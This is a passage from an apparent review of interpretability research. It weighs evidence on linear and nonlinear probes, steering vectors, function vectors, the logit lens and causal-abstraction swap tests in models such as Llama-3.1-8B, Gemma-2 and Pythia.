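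A linear probe on the last token of the response separated overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71.6% for separating overthinking from other kinds of error, where always guessing the more common class would score 66.7%. Nonlinear probes did little better. An MLP classified the errors no better than a linear probe, and a kernel method predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.720 for a linear probe.

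Liu then tried 29 versions of fixed steering on 1,273 new questions, varying the direction, layers and strength. None of them reliably improved accuracy.

| Change to the activations | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the direction for the detected type of error | −0.2 |
| Add the direction shared by all types of error | −12.1 |
| Remove the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
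| Remove a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Edit the activation with a trained MLP | +2.8 |

Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but it made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right and pushed the model towards one option letter. A fixed vector may not suit this task, because it pushes every answer the same way while the correct option varies. Timing is another problem, since the probe reads a finished response. A probe at the end of the prompt could barely detect overthinking, with 54.4% accuracy against 50% for guessing, and steering with directions fitted there made no reliable difference either.

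The loss from removing the overthinking direction suggests that the model uses something along it. Liu found that about 88% of each error direction was shared with a general direction from incorrect to correct answers, so the removal may have damaged computations the model needs for many questions. The direction could also be part of correct reasoning, and Liu notes that the data can't distinguish these explanations.

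The trained MLP could make a different change for each question. It corrected 140 wrong answers but made 104 right answers wrong. If the edit had no real effect, a net gain this large would occur about one time in 40. This is weak evidence because it came after dozens of other attempts. If the result holds up, the best edit would be nonlinear, even though a linear probe detects the errors about as well as a nonlinear one.

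### Steering towards an answer that no decoder reads

Some directions also seem to steer a model even though they can't be decoded. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without worked examples in the prompt. A function vector is the average activation on prompts with 15 worked examples minus the average on prompts with none.

Nadaf tested 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's first letter, on six models, giving 72 task-model combinations. A combination counted as steerable if adding the vector gave more than 10% accuracy. It counted as readable if the logit lens (the unembedding step applied early) ranked the right answer among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time at some layer.

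Steering and the logit lens both worked in 58 combinations. Only steering worked in 10, and only the logit lens worked in 3. For capitals on Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, although the logit lens had the answer in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time.

Nadaf then trained an MLP on the same activations, alongside a control MLP trained on randomly shuffled answers. The MLP clearly beat its control in 5 of the 10 cases. On the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the MLP had the right first letter in its top ten 91% of the time, compared with 35% for the control and 8% for the logit lens. No decoder read the other five cases, out of 72 combinations in total.

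Those five are weaker evidence than they seem. Three involve naming an object's colour, and there are so few common colours that even the control MLP had the right one in its top ten at least 88% of the time. This test therefore cannot show whether the activations contain the answer. The other two are first letters on Llama-3.1-8B and synonyms on Mistral. For each, the MLP had millions of weights to fit and only about 70 different words to learn from, so a large estimation gap is likely. Nadaf did not fit an ordinary linear probe, which might have done better with so few examples.

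The function vector also represents something different from the answer that the decoders were used to read. When Nadaf applied the unembedding step to the vectors, the top tokens were mostly unrelated to any correct answer, even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy. Nadaf concludes that a function vector works like an instruction, such as to name the capital, and that later layers then produce the answer. The vector is a difference of means, so it can probably distinguish prompts with worked examples from prompts without them. The experiment therefore shows that researchers can steer a model to an answer before the answer is readable, but not that the steering direction carries no readable information.

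### Does a large probe gap predict failed steering?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes using the probe gap, an MLP's accuracy minus the logit lens's, to predict whether steering with a difference-of-means vector will work. If neither the MLP nor the logit lens is accurate at a layer, the concept isn't there to steer. If only the MLP is accurate, the information is present but not aligned with the model's output, so steering should fail. If both are accurate, steering should work.

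The supporting evidence is mostly about the logit lens rather than the gap. Across 24 two-answer concepts and five models, the logit lens's peak accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect. Part of this correlation comes from concepts for which both were near zero. Among concepts with logit-lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was about 0.5 on two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 on the other three.

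An ordinary logistic regression probe did not help in choosing a layer to steer, because it was more than 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering had no effect.

The paper describes two exceptions. The logit lens was 27% accurate on whether a number is odd or even and 50% accurate on gender, but steering barely changed either. The paper says there was little room for improvement on gender because "she" already had a probability of about 0.4. That is hard to accept, because the probability could still have risen by 0.6, and by Shafran and Geva's formula, 0.4 is close to the level at which a probability responds most.

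The medical and function-vector studies allow a test of the gap on other data.

| Case | Logit lens | Trained decoder | Gap | Did steering work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five concept families, Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 0 | Above 0.7 (MLP) | Above 0.7 | No |
| Arithmetic, Gemma-2-2B, best layer | 0.69 | 0.90 (MLP) | 0.22 | Yes |
| Medical overthinking, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.82 (linear) | 0.23 | No |
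| Capitals, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.40 (MLP) | 0.34 | Yes |
| First letters, Gemma-2-9B chat | 0.08 | 0.91 (MLP) | 0.83 | Yes |

The accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the medical task has two classes, while the function-vector study accepts a correct answer anywhere in the top ten. Even so, the gap predicts steering poorly. Liu takes the medical gap of 0.23 to confirm the proposal, but arithmetic has almost the same gap and steers well. The logit lens accuracy of 0.59, which is not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, fits the medical result better than the gap does.

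The last two rows contradict the rule. The justification for the rule depends on the added vector passing almost directly to the output, where it has to favour a particular token. This is reasonable when the vector is added at a late layer to push the model towards one word, such as "Paris". But when a function vector is added at layer 4, 28 more layers can turn the instruction into an answer, so the vector doesn't need to line up with the answer's token. Logit-lens accuracy is useful for choosing where to push a model towards a given word, but low accuracy is no reason to rule out steering in general.

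### Why nonlinear decoders are harder to test

A linear probe gives one direction to add, remove or swap, while the direction a nonlinear probe gives depends on the activation. For example, if the target is the XOR product x₁x₂, adding (0, 2) to the activation (1, −1) gives (1, 1) and raises the product from −1 to 1, but adding it to (−1, −1) gives (−1, 1) and lowers the product from 1 to −1. Instead of adding a fixed vector, researchers can adjust each activation until the probe's prediction changes, as Li's team did with a model trained on Othello games.

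A more general method uses a reversible map φ, which can be nonlinear. The researcher transforms two activations with φ, swaps some of the transformed coordinates and converts the result back into an activation. If the model's output after every swap matches what a proposed algorithm would produce after the same swap, the model supposedly implements the algorithm. DAS is the special case in which φ only rotates the space.

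Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is uninformative if φ can be any reversible function. Under their assumptions, such a function can match a network to any algorithm that solves the same task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always give different activations, as Nikolaou's team proved for language models, and that at every layer, each possible output has an activation that produces it. An unrestricted function can then do the computation itself, as a powerful enough probe can, by identifying the input from the activation, working out what the algorithm would do after the swap, and choosing an activation that produces that output.

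They also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task uses sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible nonlinear map, the swaps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps did well only once the model had learned the task.

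The nonlinear maps failed on test sentences containing names that were not in the training sentences. A convincing nonlinear result should therefore hold for new inputs, and it should also disappear in an untrained network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences use a nonlinear code, but that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a variable stored nonlinearly.

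### Linear swaps can also mislead

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose x₁ is 1 for a feminine subject and −1 for a masculine one, and the later layers ignore it, while raising x₂ makes a plural verb more likely. If a feminine source and a masculine base both have x₂ = 0, replacing the base's component along v = (1, 1)/√2 with the source's adds (1, 1) to the base activation. This raises x₂ and so the chance of a plural verb. The result would therefore look like evidence that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are", although the swap itself created that link.

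Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a map that rotates the space and then stretches two of its dimensions. They found a similar pattern in how Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. Swapping values along one of the map's directions made the model act as if it had or hadn't carried a one, which, on its own, would suggest a carrying step. However, removing the two-dimensional plane containing that direction lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model normally adds without using the plane, but not proof, because the model might have compensated for the removal.

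The same doubt applies to DAS, the reference in Emneby's birth-year experiment, because the model may not normally use a direction that makes swaps work. The risk is smaller there because that version of DAS looked for a single direction without any stretching. In the Pythia and Llama experiments, maps of this simpler kind were much less successful at producing false links, though Sutter and colleagues proved that they can still do so under stricter conditions. Emneby and colleagues did not report what happens to Llama's answers when the ridge or DAS direction is removed, which would test whether those answers depend on either direction.
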